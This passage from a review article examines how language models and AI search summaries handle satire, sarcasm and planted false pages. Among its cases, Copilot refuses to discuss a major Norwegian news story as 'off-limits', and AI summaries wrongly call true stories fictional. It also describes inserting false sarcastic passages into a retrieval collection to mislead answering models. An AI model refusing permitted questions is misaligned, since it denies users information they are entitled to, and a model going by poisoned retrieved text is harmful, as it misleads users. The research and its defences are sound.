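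The highest accuracy was 57.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. When uncertain, the models tended to answer either "not sarcastic" or "deadpan" (sarcasm in a flat, emotionless tone). Deadpan was the most frequent wrong answer across the types. This matters for satire because spoof news reports are deadpan by design, and ordinary factual writing also has a flat tone, so a model can't use tone to tell them apart.

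With step-by-step reasoning, Claude correctly identified 33% of the deadpan lines. When Gao, Jeong and colleagues told it to compare the emotion of the line with the emotion of the situation, this rose to 50%, close to the 55% agreement among people. But the prompt also made Claude more likely to see sarcasm in sincere lines, and the share it recognised as sincere fell from 91% to 66%. The models could also mistake playfulness for sarcasm. All of them classified an exchange about walking down "Liars' Lane" as obnoxious sarcasm, though the annotators had marked it as not sarcastic.

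Fine-tuned models have continued to do well on narrower tasks. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested ten small models on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half satire and half fake news. MiniLM, which is small enough to run cheaply at scale, was right 87.58% of the time, slightly ahead of RoBERTa at 87.36%. This is a fair result for texts that averaged only 83 characters.

This test is less informative about search than it looks. Its non-satirical titles all came from misleading or manipulated content, not ordinary, truthful news, whereas a search system mostly has to distinguish satire from sincere pages. The models had also trained on thousands of similar titles, and half of the test titles were satire, a far higher share than on the web.

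### Newer models and harder texts

Two studies from 2026 seem to give conflicting results for newer models. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 social media posts about academic research into praise, criticism, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the labels. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model that can run on a personal computer, matched the labels on only 4% of the hard-sarcasm posts.

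GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these posts. A post was labelled only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on the label, and Haman then checked the labels. This method deliberately leaves out ambiguous posts. Because language models produced the sarcasm and other language models recognised it, scores near 100% are less surprising than they would be for real posts. The smallest model's failure is more informative because the sarcasm was clear.

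Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) used much harder material in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. They took single sentences from Romanian satirical and regular news, replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, and mixed in words from English, German, French or Italian. Human reviewers approved 391 of these altered sentences, all from 50 originals. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models scored between 55% and 61% macro-F1 on them.

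The newer models did no better than the older one. GPT-5 scored 61.1% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 61.8%, rising to 72.6% after fine-tuning. On the Romanian sentences without foreign words, GPT-6 Luna scored 68.1% and the fine-tuned Gemma 78.3%. Mixing languages therefore explains part of the difficulty, but a single sentence without names is hard to classify even in plain Romanian.

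Smădu and colleagues removed the names so that models could not rely on associations with particular people or parties. This also removed much of what makes political satire recognisable, because a reader sees only that an unnamed person has made an announcement at an unnamed organisation. Satire in search snippets should be easier to recognise, since snippets normally keep the names. However, the sentences resemble snippets more closely than whole articles do, and the low scores suggest that a model given one sentence of a joke may have little evidence that it is satire.

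The models again mistook serious text for satire and satire for serious text. Gemma 3 27B, from the previous generation, labelled 76% of the serious Romanian sentences as satire, and 98% after Smădu and colleagues replaced random words with foreign ones. GPT-5 mini mislabelled between 26% and 30% of the serious sentences, however the researchers mixed the languages, but it missed more of the satire in the mixed sentences.

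### Finding what the joke is about

Someone who understands a satirical article usually knows both that it is a joke and what it is mocking. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested whether language models could explain the joke in 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They told the models that the articles were satire, so the test did not measure whether the models could detect it.

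Each model received the headline and full text, and could run up to four rounds of web searches, each returning three results. It had to describe the real event, person or phenomenon behind the article and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers from 1 to 5. For the real target, an answer scored 1 if it was entirely wrong or named no real target, 2 if it had the right general topic but the wrong details, and 5 if it was fully accurate and specific.

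Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had average scores between 1.68 and 2.33 for naming the target. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged just over 4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.48 or 4.54, depending on the prompt.

Roughly half of the small models' answers scored 1, often because they presented the article's inventions as real. One example was an Onion story about a man disappointed to reach the bottom of an ice cream carton "Right When He Was Hitting His Stride". Under both prompts, the model identified the man and his carton as the real subject. The judge commented that the article was mocking the use of sports language for overeating. The prompts had identified the articles as satire, but these models still reported the fiction as fact, so labelling an article as satire would not necessarily help a small model separate the true parts from the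 invented ones.

In another case, Betoota joked that Canada was a struggling "minnow nation" surprised by its first gold medal at the Winter Olympics. The model identified a real Canadian skier and a real medal, but accepted that Canada was an underdog. In a third case, the article was about a fictional woman who announces that she will read 20 books in a year. The model described her as a real influencer with over 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment. The model could search the web, so some of these details may have come from a real person with the same name, but Gupta and colleagues treat them as fabricated.

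The researchers also compared two prompts. One just asked for an explanation. The other used the literary idea of an unreliable narrator, a storyteller whose account the reader is not supposed to accept, and asked the model to set out what the narrator presents, what the author really believes and how the gap between them creates the joke. This improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. Another prompt with the same steps but no literary terms did even better in seven of eight comparisons, so the benefit probably came from breaking up the task. Neither prompt helped much in identifying the real target, where the small models were weakest.

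The large gap between small and frontier models is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The two GPT-5.6 models answered questions about only 100 articles, all from Betoota. The single AI judge had no reference answers, so it could have missed errors about recent Australian events. To check the judge, three of the study's authors marked 50 answers from one small model. They agreed well about the target, with a reliability of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but poorly about the explanations, at 0.36. The frontier models' near-perfect explanation scores of 4.91 to 5.00 therefore deserve less trust than their target scores.

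All the small models were better at identifying the type of narrator in The Onion than in Betoota. This might be because they are more familiar with American satire, or because the two sites differ in style and subjects. Local knowledge would help with jokes about a town council or a regional politician, and a search engine is likely to find few serious pages on these subjects.

### Why most alarms can be false

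Benchmarks often contain about as much satire as serious writing, but satire is rare on the web, so a detector's accuracy on a benchmark means something different there. Calculating the difference requires the detector's *sensitivity*, or recall, which is the share of satirical pages it flags, and its *specificity*, which is the share of sincere pages it does not flag.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 87% of satirical pages and 87% of sincere ones, similar to the accuracy of the best model in WISE. It checks 10,000 pages, of which 1% are satire (the *base rate*). The detector flags 87 of the 100 satirical pages, but it also flags 1,287 of the 9,900 sincere ones. Only about 6% of the 1,374 flagged pages are satire.

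The general formula, with s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the base rate, is:

share of alarms that are correct = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

At the same sensitivity and base rate, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The tendency to label sincere texts as sarcastic is therefore a serious weakness. It lowers a model's score somewhat on a balanced benchmark, but in a search engine it could remove large numbers of good pages while catching only a few satirical ones.

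The effect of unfamiliar publishers is also much larger when satire is rare. If 1% of pages were satire, about 91% of the pages that Stöckl's classifier flagged as satire would be correctly flagged for publishers it had trained on, but only about 9% for the two it had never seen. The corresponding F1 scores, 96.9% and 76.3%, are much closer together.

The 1% base rate is an assumption, and the true rate varies between searches. In a data void, such as the question about how many rocks to eat, satire can make up a large part of the relevant pages. The same detector's alarms would be correct 43% of the time if one in ten retrieved pages were satire, and 87% of the time if half were. An alarm therefore deserves more weight when the query has few serious answers.

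### How people compare

People misread satire too. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023) analysed responses from 480 Democrats and Republicans to a survey that questioned Americans every two weeks for six months in 2019. The survey asked about 120 political falsehoods circulating widely at the time, 48 of which had started as satirical news. A "non-trivial number" of respondents believed claims that came from satire, but the proportion was smaller than for falsehoods from other misleading sources.

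The survey measured whether people believed the claims, not whether they could recognise satire. Poulsen and colleagues asked about the claims without showing anyone a satirical article. Some people may have heard a claim from someone who repeated it as true, which would put them in much the same position as a model that receives a sentence without its source. People could also reject a claim because it was absurd, without realising that it had begun as a joke.

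Drawing on earlier research, Poulsen and colleagues suggest several reasons why people miss satire. Readers may not know enough about the events to notice the exaggeration, or may not make the effort. Written satire also has fewer signals than satire on television, where the audience's laughter marks the punchline. A lack of knowledge or signals can also affect models. Political loyalty may affect people more than models. For example, many conservative viewers of *The Colbert Report* thought that its host, a comedian playing a conservative pundit, was really mocking liberals.

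*Sarc7* allows a more direct comparison, because a fifth annotator labelled the same lines as the models. In identifying the type of sarcasm, this trained reader reached a macro-F1 of 67% against the agreed labels, while the best model, Gemini 2.5, reached 37%. People did much better at telling whether a line was sarcastic at all, agreeing on 95% of the sincere ones. The models in that study are now more than a year old, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on Betoota's articles suggest that the gap between models and people has narrowed for whole articles, at least when someone has told the model that it is reading satire.

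## What a model does with sarcastic passages when asked for facts

A model that recognises jokes on a benchmark may still report one as fact in a search summary, because its task there is to answer a question. The model may well identify the humour site's article about Eastmere as satire if asked whether it is. But when a user asks whether residents need a wheelbarrow licence, the same model looks for a rule, a date and a price, and the article contains all three. An instruction to rely only on the supplied text makes the model less likely to use its general knowledge that towns don't license wheelbarrows.

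A model can therefore read a joke literally because it failed to detect it, or because it could have detected it but didn't use that information in its answer. Better detection would fix only the first problem.

### Recognising a clue without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this gap for a different clue, a source's track record. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree about something such as an object's location. One source's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. If source B supports answer B, the effect of the swap is:

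effect = Pr(model picks B when B's source has the better record) − Pr(model picks B when A's source does)

A model that ignores track records scores 0 points, and one that always sides with the better source scores 100. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Correctly named the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
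| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Nearly all of these models could identify the more reliable source, but some barely used that information. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all six answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time, so they could follow the scenarios. None of the scenarios involved satire, but the results show that even models from 2026 can recognise a clue without using it.

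### The Georgia Tech experiment

*Reading with Intent* (2024), by Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the company Symbl.ai, is the most direct test with sarcasm. The team started with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that comes with 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each test question, a retriever (the program that finds relevant passages) picked the top 200, for a total of 971,384 different passages.

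Llama 3 70B then rewrote these passages in two ways. One version was sarcastic but kept the facts. For the other, the model first altered some facts, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it, and then made the result sarcastic. Eleven other models answered the questions from ten passages each, under four conditions:

| Passages supplied | Average of 11 models | Llama2-70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Qwen2-1.5B |
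|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 44.9% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 35.5% |
| All sarcastic, facts kept | 45.1% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| False sarcastic passages placed next to correct ones | 39.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% | 28.4% |
| False sarcastic passages added to the collection, then a new search | 41.2% | 46.2% | 46.7% | 30.7% |

Sarcasm alone made little difference. Llama2-70B's score fell the most, by 2 points, and some models improved slightly. False sarcastic passages did more damage. They lowered each model's score by 3.1 to 7.1 points when the researchers placed them by hand, and by 2.5 to 4.8 points when the retriever selected them.

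The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B scored 41.4% in the hand-placed condition, where each false passage came just before a correct one, and 45.5% when the researchers put the correct passage first. The second score almost matched the 45.6% it got with the original text. A false passage may do much less harm if the model reads a correct one before it, but the researchers tested this on only one model.

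Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to treat sarcasm as a sign that a passage may be false. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't test models on the same false facts in a plain tone, which might have misled them just as much. The researchers had such passages, since they altered the facts before adding the sarcasm, but they don't report how models answered questions using them.

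Sarcasm was also a poor guide to truth in this experiment because the hand-placed condition included both true and false sarcastic passages. A model that distrusted all sarcasm would have rejected some good evidence. The instructions for altering facts called for subtle, realistic changes, which are hard to detect from the claim alone. A reader can tell that The Onion's claim about eating rocks is wrong, but not that a date in a sarcastic encyclopedia passage has been slightly changed.

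Another possible cause is that a language model wrote the false passages, while people wrote the correct ones beside them. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models one machine-written and one retrieved passage, only one of which led to the right answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when the machine-written passage was right, but only 18% of the time when the retrieved one was. This preference for machine-written text may be weaker in the sarcasm experiment, because the sarcastic passages were rewrites of Wikipedia, whereas Tan and colleagues' were written to answer the question and so were unusually similar to it.

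The scoring was also approximate, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. It marked "Christopher Lloyd" wrong because the reference included the actor's middle name. It also accepted a list of several possible composers for a film because the list included the two correct ones. The scores don't measure how many wrong answers repeated a false passage.

The sarcasm was easy to detect. A small classifier that the team had trained on Reddit comments separated sarcastic from plain passages with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 66.9% on the Reddit comments. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic sarcasm was probably too easy to detect. They didn't report whether the eleven answering models could detect it, so, unlike in the test of track records, we can only infer that the models recognized the sarcasm but didn't use that information when answering. The models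 are also old (Llama 2 dates from 2023), and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

### Do retrievers favour sarcasm?

Reichman and colleagues also examined how often three retrievers selected the false sarcastic passages. These made up 4.5% of the enlarged collection but 9.7% to 16.2% of the top results. With them added, the share of questions whose top result was a correct passage fell by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points.

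The researchers describe the sarcastic passages as over-represented, but every one was a rewrite of a passage that had already ranked in the top 200 for a test question, so it was much more relevant to these questions than a typical passage among the 21 million. A fairer comparison is between each rewrite and its original. If a retriever ranked both equally, rewrites would take about half of the top places. With GPL, the retriever that had picked the originals, they took only 11.8% of first places and 23.2% of the top five. GPL therefore seems to have ranked the originals higher, though this could be due to either the altered facts or the tone.

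A rival explanation for the over-representation is that retrievers favour machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on collections that contained both human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher places more weight:

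Δ = human share − machine share, where the result in place i has weight 1 / log₂(1 + i)

For the five retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages, Δ on Natural Questions was between −0.042 and −0.099, so machine-written passages took about 52% to 55% of the weighted places. Other retrievers varied, and some strongly preferred human writing. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also found no uniform preference among retrievers without this kind of training.

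A preference this small can't explain why sarcastic passages appeared at two to four times their share of the collection. The way the researchers made the passages is a better explanation, so the experiment provides no good evidence that sarcasm helps a page rank highly.

### Instructions, tags and rewriting

The researchers tried to improve the models' reading with a prompt that told them to pay attention to the intent behind each passage and tagged each passage as sarcastic or not. With perfectly accurate tags, average accuracy rose from 39.7% to 40.9% when false passages sat next to correct ones. It also rose from 44.9% to 45.6% on the original text, which contained no added sarcasm, so more than half of the first gain may have had nothing to do with sarcasm.

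In practice, a classifier would have to supply the tags. Reichman and colleagues write that their prompt improves results for the Llama 2 and Mistral families, but in their table Llama2-70B did worse with the classifier's tags than with the ordinary prompt in all four conditions, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. With perfect tags, it did better than with the ordinary prompt in all four. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, so its mistakes seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. Small changes in a prompt can affect these models in ways that are hard to explain, and gains of a point or two deserve some caution.

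The team tested the instruction and the tags separately on Llama2-7B:

| Prompt | Original text | False sarcastic passages next to correct ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.6% | 41.4% | 4.2 points |
| Instruction only | 49.2% | 45.8% | 3.4 points |
| Tags only | 45.5% | 43.8% | 1.7 points |
| Both | 49.6% | 45.5% | 4.1 points |

The instruction raised accuracy most, so Reichman and colleagues consider it more important, but it helped almost as much on text with no sarcasm. The tags left accuracy on the original text unchanged and more than halved the accuracy lost to false sarcastic passages, which is closer to what a defence against satire should do. It is unclear why this advantage disappeared when the team combined the tags with the instruction.

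Tags can also make a model discard too much. Gupta and colleagues tagged each sentence of satirical articles as real or exaggerated before small models explained the joke. The tags lowered the models' scores for identifying the real target in 14 of 16 comparisons, probably because the models ignored real events mentioned in sentences tagged as exaggerated. Some tags were probably also wrong, since a small model had written them.

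A model may need to be told how to use a satire label. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that restating the sources' track records and other relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising the same facts more clearly made almost no further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points with any prompt. If satire labels work similarly, telling a model that a page is satirical may work better when the model is also told not to report the page's claims as fact, though some small models may ignore both.

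The length of the answer may matter as well. When Reichman and colleagues limited answers to between one and three words, their prompt did slightly worse on average than the ordinary one. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models serious-sounding questions based on satire and other false material, which the models answered from their training, without retrieved passages. Instructions to be brief significantly reduced 11 models' resistance to misinformation, by up to 20%. Short answers, including most search summaries, leave little room to explain that a question rests on a joke.

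*Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested rewriting sarcastic passages in a neutral tone before the answering model read them. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to do the rewriting and tested four answering models, using the earlier prompt and classifier tags as the baseline. On sarcastic passages with correct facts, accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points. Llama2-70B gained the most, 5.9 points, but part of that gain only recovered accuracy it had lost when the team added the tags.

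Rewriting hardly changed the average score when the sarcastic passages contained false facts. For the hand-placed passages, the researchers report a change of −0.35 points, although the scores in their table give +0.35. Individual results varied more, with Llama2-70B gaining 4.5 points and Llama2-7B losing 3.1.

This method is risky for satire because it removes the tone that might have helped the model recognise it. In one of the team's examples, a sarcastic comment defends "Glorious Best Buy" and says that a computer is "only $1999.99". The neutral version states only the price. That is fine if the price is correct, but the same method would make an invented wheelbarrow licence look like an ordinary council rule.

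### What models find convincing

When a joke appears among serious pages, the model also has to decide which page to believe. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which side it took. Each passage met at least five opponents, in both orders, and received a win rate:

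win rate = comparisons in which the model sided with the passage / all comparisons involving it

The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models. For all except GPT-4, passages closer in meaning to the question had a much higher win rate. They also edited passages to see what would change the win rate. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more objective, generally made no difference or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question, although this added no evidence.

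This may help explain why the AI summary repeated the forum joke about glue on pizza instead of better advice, since the answering model, like the search engine, probably treated the thread as relevant. But Wan and colleagues didn't test satire, and they used models from 2023 and deliberately left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings. Models that receive this information might choose differently.

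Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had little connection with which passages the models' answers agreed with. Asking a model how convincing a page is may therefore be a poor way to predict whether it will repeat what the page says.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, examined the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open models two equally plausible claims about a fictional person or thing, first without sources and then with an invented source for each. For a claim A from source x, they calculated:

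source preference = Pr(A with sources named) − Pr(A without sources)

The models generally favored information from government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Asking the models directly which source was more credible usually strengthened these preferences, but reversed them in 38 of 195 comparisons.

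The newspapers in this study didn't exist, so the models could judge them only by a name and sometimes a circulation figure. A model that doesn't recognise a satirical site with a name like The Betoota Advocate could trust it in the same way, and giving the model the site's name would then make the joke more believable.

Repeating a less trusted source's claim could reverse these preferences, so that models chose it over a claim from a more trusted source. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. Without such training, a joke copied by several websites could outweigh a single correction, even if all the copies come from the same prank.

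## Ways to keep satire from being reported as fact

A search company can try to keep satire from being reported as fact when it classifies sources, builds the prompt, or words the answer. The later steps can catch satire that the earlier ones miss, but only if the clues that it is satire are still available.

### Withholding the summary

The simplest remedy is to show no summary when the question makes no sense or the best matches are jokes. In 2022, Google announced that it had done something similar for featured snippets by training its systems to recognise false premises. Its example was a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which had produced a snippet with the correct date of the assassination. The change cut snippets for such questions by 40%. Google also began checking the short answers highlighted above snippets against other high-quality sources, and showing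 a notice when it had little confidence in the results as a whole. Two years later, an AI Overview recommended eating rocks, so either these checks did not cover the new summaries or they failed.

Google wrote in May 2024 that it had since made more than a dozen technical improvements. It described these:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, and limits on satire and humour
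- limits on user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could offer misleading advice
- restrictions on queries for which overviews were not proving helpful
- further restrictions on health queries, on top of existing safeguards for news and health.

Google gave no figures for the effect of any of these. "Limited" could mean that it removes satire, ranks it lower, or drops it only for certain questions. Outsiders have little evidence of which it does, apart from later failures.

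The filter for nonsensical queries has missed some. In 2025, SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reported that some random phrases still produced overviews with invented content, though others did not.

Before the changes, a Google overview included a volcano story from The Needling, a satirical publication. The later jokes came from a parody paper, a local news site, an encyclopedia and a reporter's personal website, none of which is a satirical publication. Google may now screen out well-known humour sites and still miss jokes published elsewhere, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't see which jokes its filters stopped.

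Google has since made more use of forums. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI answers would include previews of online discussions and social media posts, with details such as the author's or community's name beside the link. This need not conflict with the 2024 limits, because a quotation presented as one person's view is easier to doubt than the same words in Google's own voice. A community name such as r/poisonai would also warn readers that a post may be meant to mislead AI.

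### Lists of satirical sites

Excluding known satirical sites is easy. Google lets developers who connect its models to Google Search exclude specific domains, so a developer could exclude The Onion, The Needling and any others they know of.

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an error that a list of satirical sites would have prevented. When Dutch evaluators asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, without mentioning that the site was satirical. In the same test, Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical Radio France column about the hostility that arriving at a "left-wing" family dinner in a Tesla could provoke. A list of satirical sites would not have prevented that error. Blocking Radio France's whole website to exclude one column would remove a great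 deal of real news, so a useful list would need entries for sections and columns as well as domains.

Someone also has to decide what counts as satire. The *Satire Policy* of Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, requires, among other things, that an untrue story be funny and criticise or mock something. The April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts might not qualify, since it is hard to say whom it mocked. A search system needs a broader category that covers anything the author did not expect readers to believe for long.

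### Labels that machines can read

Publishers know which of their articles are satire, so it makes sense to ask them to label it. In 2009, Google required publishers to tag satirical articles in the file that listed their articles for Google News (Golding, *A new face to Google News Sitemaps*, 2009). By December 2019, the tag had disappeared from Google's instructions, and a Google representative was still checking whether the company had stopped supporting it (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google News Stopped Supporting Stock Tickers & Genre?*, 2019).

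Google also offered a satire label through Publisher Center, its tool for news publishers. Publishers could label one section or a whole site (Google's example was The Onion). Google News might then show the word "Satire" beside the publication's name, but Google treated the label as a hint that its systems could ignore.

It is unclear whether Google News's satire label still has any effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News Confirms Killing Off Several Publisher Features* quotes a Google employee as saying that the company was keeping the satire tag while dropping other features. Google (2025) later removed the Google News section from Publisher Center and began generating publications' pages automatically. That announcement does not mention content labels, although a training page, Google News Initiative's *Get started on Google News with Publisher Center*, tells publishers to add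 them. Even if the label still works in Google News, it would not necessarily reach an AI summary.

Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to machines, has a more general label called *SatiricalArticle*. It is for articles that are mainly satirical and so "unlikely to be literally true". Eastmere's humour site could add this label to the code of its wheelbarrow article without changing what readers see. But the label is "pending", meaning it still needs wider review and feedback from people who use it. Publishers can also state an article's genre using a longer list of standard news codes, according to *Markup for News*.

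Satirists may not want to use such labels. Brickley (2012) raised the idea of a satirical article type on a web standards mailing list after a friend did a search, decided that a false story about Mitt Romney looked real, and shared it. The page's code described the story as an ordinary article, and the disclaimer was on a separate page. Brickley doubted that publishers of such stories would support the label, because it would slow the spread of the outrage that brought them readers.

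Google does not promise to use the label either. In its guide to AI search, Google tells site owners that they don't need special schema.org markup, and it does not mention satire. It may still use the label without saying so, but that gives publishers little reason to add one. Google also withdraws support for labels, and its *Latest documentation updates* records that in June 2025 it began phasing out support in Search for ClaimReview, the markup for fact checks. In March 2026, it extended the markup for forums to make the structure of comment threads clearer. This could help a system identify the glue advice as one user's reply, but not as a joke.

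A publisher can label satire in the visible text without relying on a company to support a particular format. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas labeled its April Fools' entries this way, but Google's overviews still reported them as fact, and the encyclopedia acknowledges that a few people fall for them each year too. A label is more likely to reach the model if it is in the headline or in the sentence that makes the claim, but putting it there also spoils the joke. Spoiling the joke matters less for an April Fools' story after April 1.

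### Tracing copies

Listing or labeling a satire site doesn't identify copies of its articles on other sites. A search engine could find these copies by comparing each retrieved passage with a collection of known satire. It would split both texts into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and count how many they share. A repost will share most of its runs with the original, while two articles written independently will share very few.

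ResFrac's page about eating rocks would have been easy to match, and it also linked to The Onion. A rewritten version is harder to find. The article for learner drivers that repeated the Cwmbran record, for example, may have shared only a number and a place name with the original prank. The search engine also needs reliable dates to tell which text came first, because a satirist may have copied the opening of a real report.

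AI assistants already have trouble attributing copied articles that state their origin. In their toolkit, the EBU and BBC describe how Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies, even though the bylines also named an agency.

Tracing the original would also help a system describe the copy correctly. Schema.org's fact-checking label *SatireOrParodyContent*, for images and videos, takes account of how they were shared. A satirical video reposted without explanation is more likely to be rated "missing context". The same distinction would suit ResFrac's copy of The Onion's article.

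### Context in the prompt

A search engine normally has a page's publisher, date and title, and often its section and the site's description of itself. It could include these with every passage it gives the model. With the sentence about the £12 wheelbarrow licence, the model might receive the site's name, its motto ("All the news we could invent"), the section "Council Capers" and the date, 1 April. This would add a few dozen words per passage, but a clue at the top or bottom of the page could reach the model even if it doesn't match the query.

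Some indirect evidence suggests that information from outside the text helps. Gupta and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which a satire detector that used both the headline and the picture did better than detectors that used only one. But that research tested detection, and models that detect a clue do not always use it when they answer a question. The prompt should therefore also tell the model what to do with a page that appears to be satirical.

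A publisher's name is not enough to identify satire, because a model with no data on De Speld may treat it as an ordinary newspaper. The site's description could be more useful, but publishers write their own descriptions, and a hoaxer can write "this is not satire", as Germain did in the hot-dog experiment. A sensible rule would be to believe a satire label, since few publishers of true reports would gain by adding one, but not to trust a page more because it is labelled serious.

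Google already shows readers some of this information. Since the update that Budaraju announced, desktop users can hover over a link in an AI answer to see details such as the site's name or the page's title. Google does not say in that announcement whether the model also receives these details, and the preview helps only readers who think to check.

### Attribution and abstention

If a joke reaches the model, the answer can still attribute the claim to its source. "The Onion, a satirical newspaper, joked that people should eat one small rock a day" is true, even though the advice is false. The source's description matters as much as its name, because "according to The Onion" would warn most Americans but not someone who had never heard of it. "According to ResFrac, a geological software company" would have made the advice more convincing.

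The model can also avoid stating a claim as fact when only one page supports it. An example reported by ProPublica illustrates the need for this. Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a legally registered company, but its website appears to be entirely fictional. Google's AI Overview seemed to confirm that the business was genuine. When the reporter searched for an award the company claimed to have won, another overview listed the company among the "notable recipients".

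Requiring a second source would also have stopped the hot-dog ranking, at least until other sites repeated it. But counting pages is not enough, because the second page may be a copy of the first. The rabies hoax would have met a simple two-page requirement once WKNA49 published its version.

The rule also excludes many true facts that appear on only one page. Eastmere council's website may be the only place that gives the price of a parking permit, and it is the right place to look. A better rule would accept a single source that has authority over the matter, such as a council on its own charges, and require independent support in other cases.

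Declining to confirm a claim is different from denying it. In an example from the EBU and BBC, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made the gesture. For the wheelbarrow question, a careful answer would be that the council has no page about such a licence and that the only mention is on a humour site, which would tell the newcomer more than a refusal or a plain "no".

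### When a true report looks like a joke

In 2025, Google's AI Overviews made the opposite mistake with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the body run by Elon Musk to cut US government spending. When a user of the social network Bluesky searched for the number of deaths caused by DOGE's cuts, the overview called DOGE "fictional" and attributed it to "a political satire or conspiracy theory", according to Gizmodo's *Google Is Telling People DOGE Never Existed*. Gizmodo's reporter reproduced the result.

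None of the sources the overview cited supported this. The closest was a page by Democrats on the House Budget Committee, "The So-Called 'DOGE'", which explained that DOGE was an organisation in the Executive Office of the President but not a cabinet-level agency. The overview may have turned "not a full department" into "not real", and the page's sceptical title may have contributed. Google told Gizmodo that the overview was "clearly incorrect" and broke its policies on civic information, but did not explain the cause, so there is no evidence that the limits on satire introduced in 2024 were responsible.

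When a summary wrongly calls something real satire, the error should be easier to catch than a missed joke. None of the cited pages contained the claim that DOGE was satire, so an ordinary check of the summary against its sources should have rejected it. A company could require at least one source for any statement that something is a joke or does not exist.

Other assistants have also rejected true stories. Two NASA astronauts spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, it called the idea "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. Copilot refused to discuss one of Norway's biggest recent news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits". The EBU and BBC list both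 as failures and note that such refusals generally come from guardrails the companies have added.

How suspicious a system should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a page is satire, J the harm of reporting a joke as fact and T the harm of suppressing a true report. Leaving the page out does less expected harm when p × J is greater than (1 − p) × T, or:

p > T / (J + T)

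If reporting satire as fact and leaving out a genuine page are equally bad, the system should leave out a page only when it is more likely than not to be satire. If reporting satire as fact is ten times worse, the system should leave out any page with more than a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of being satire.

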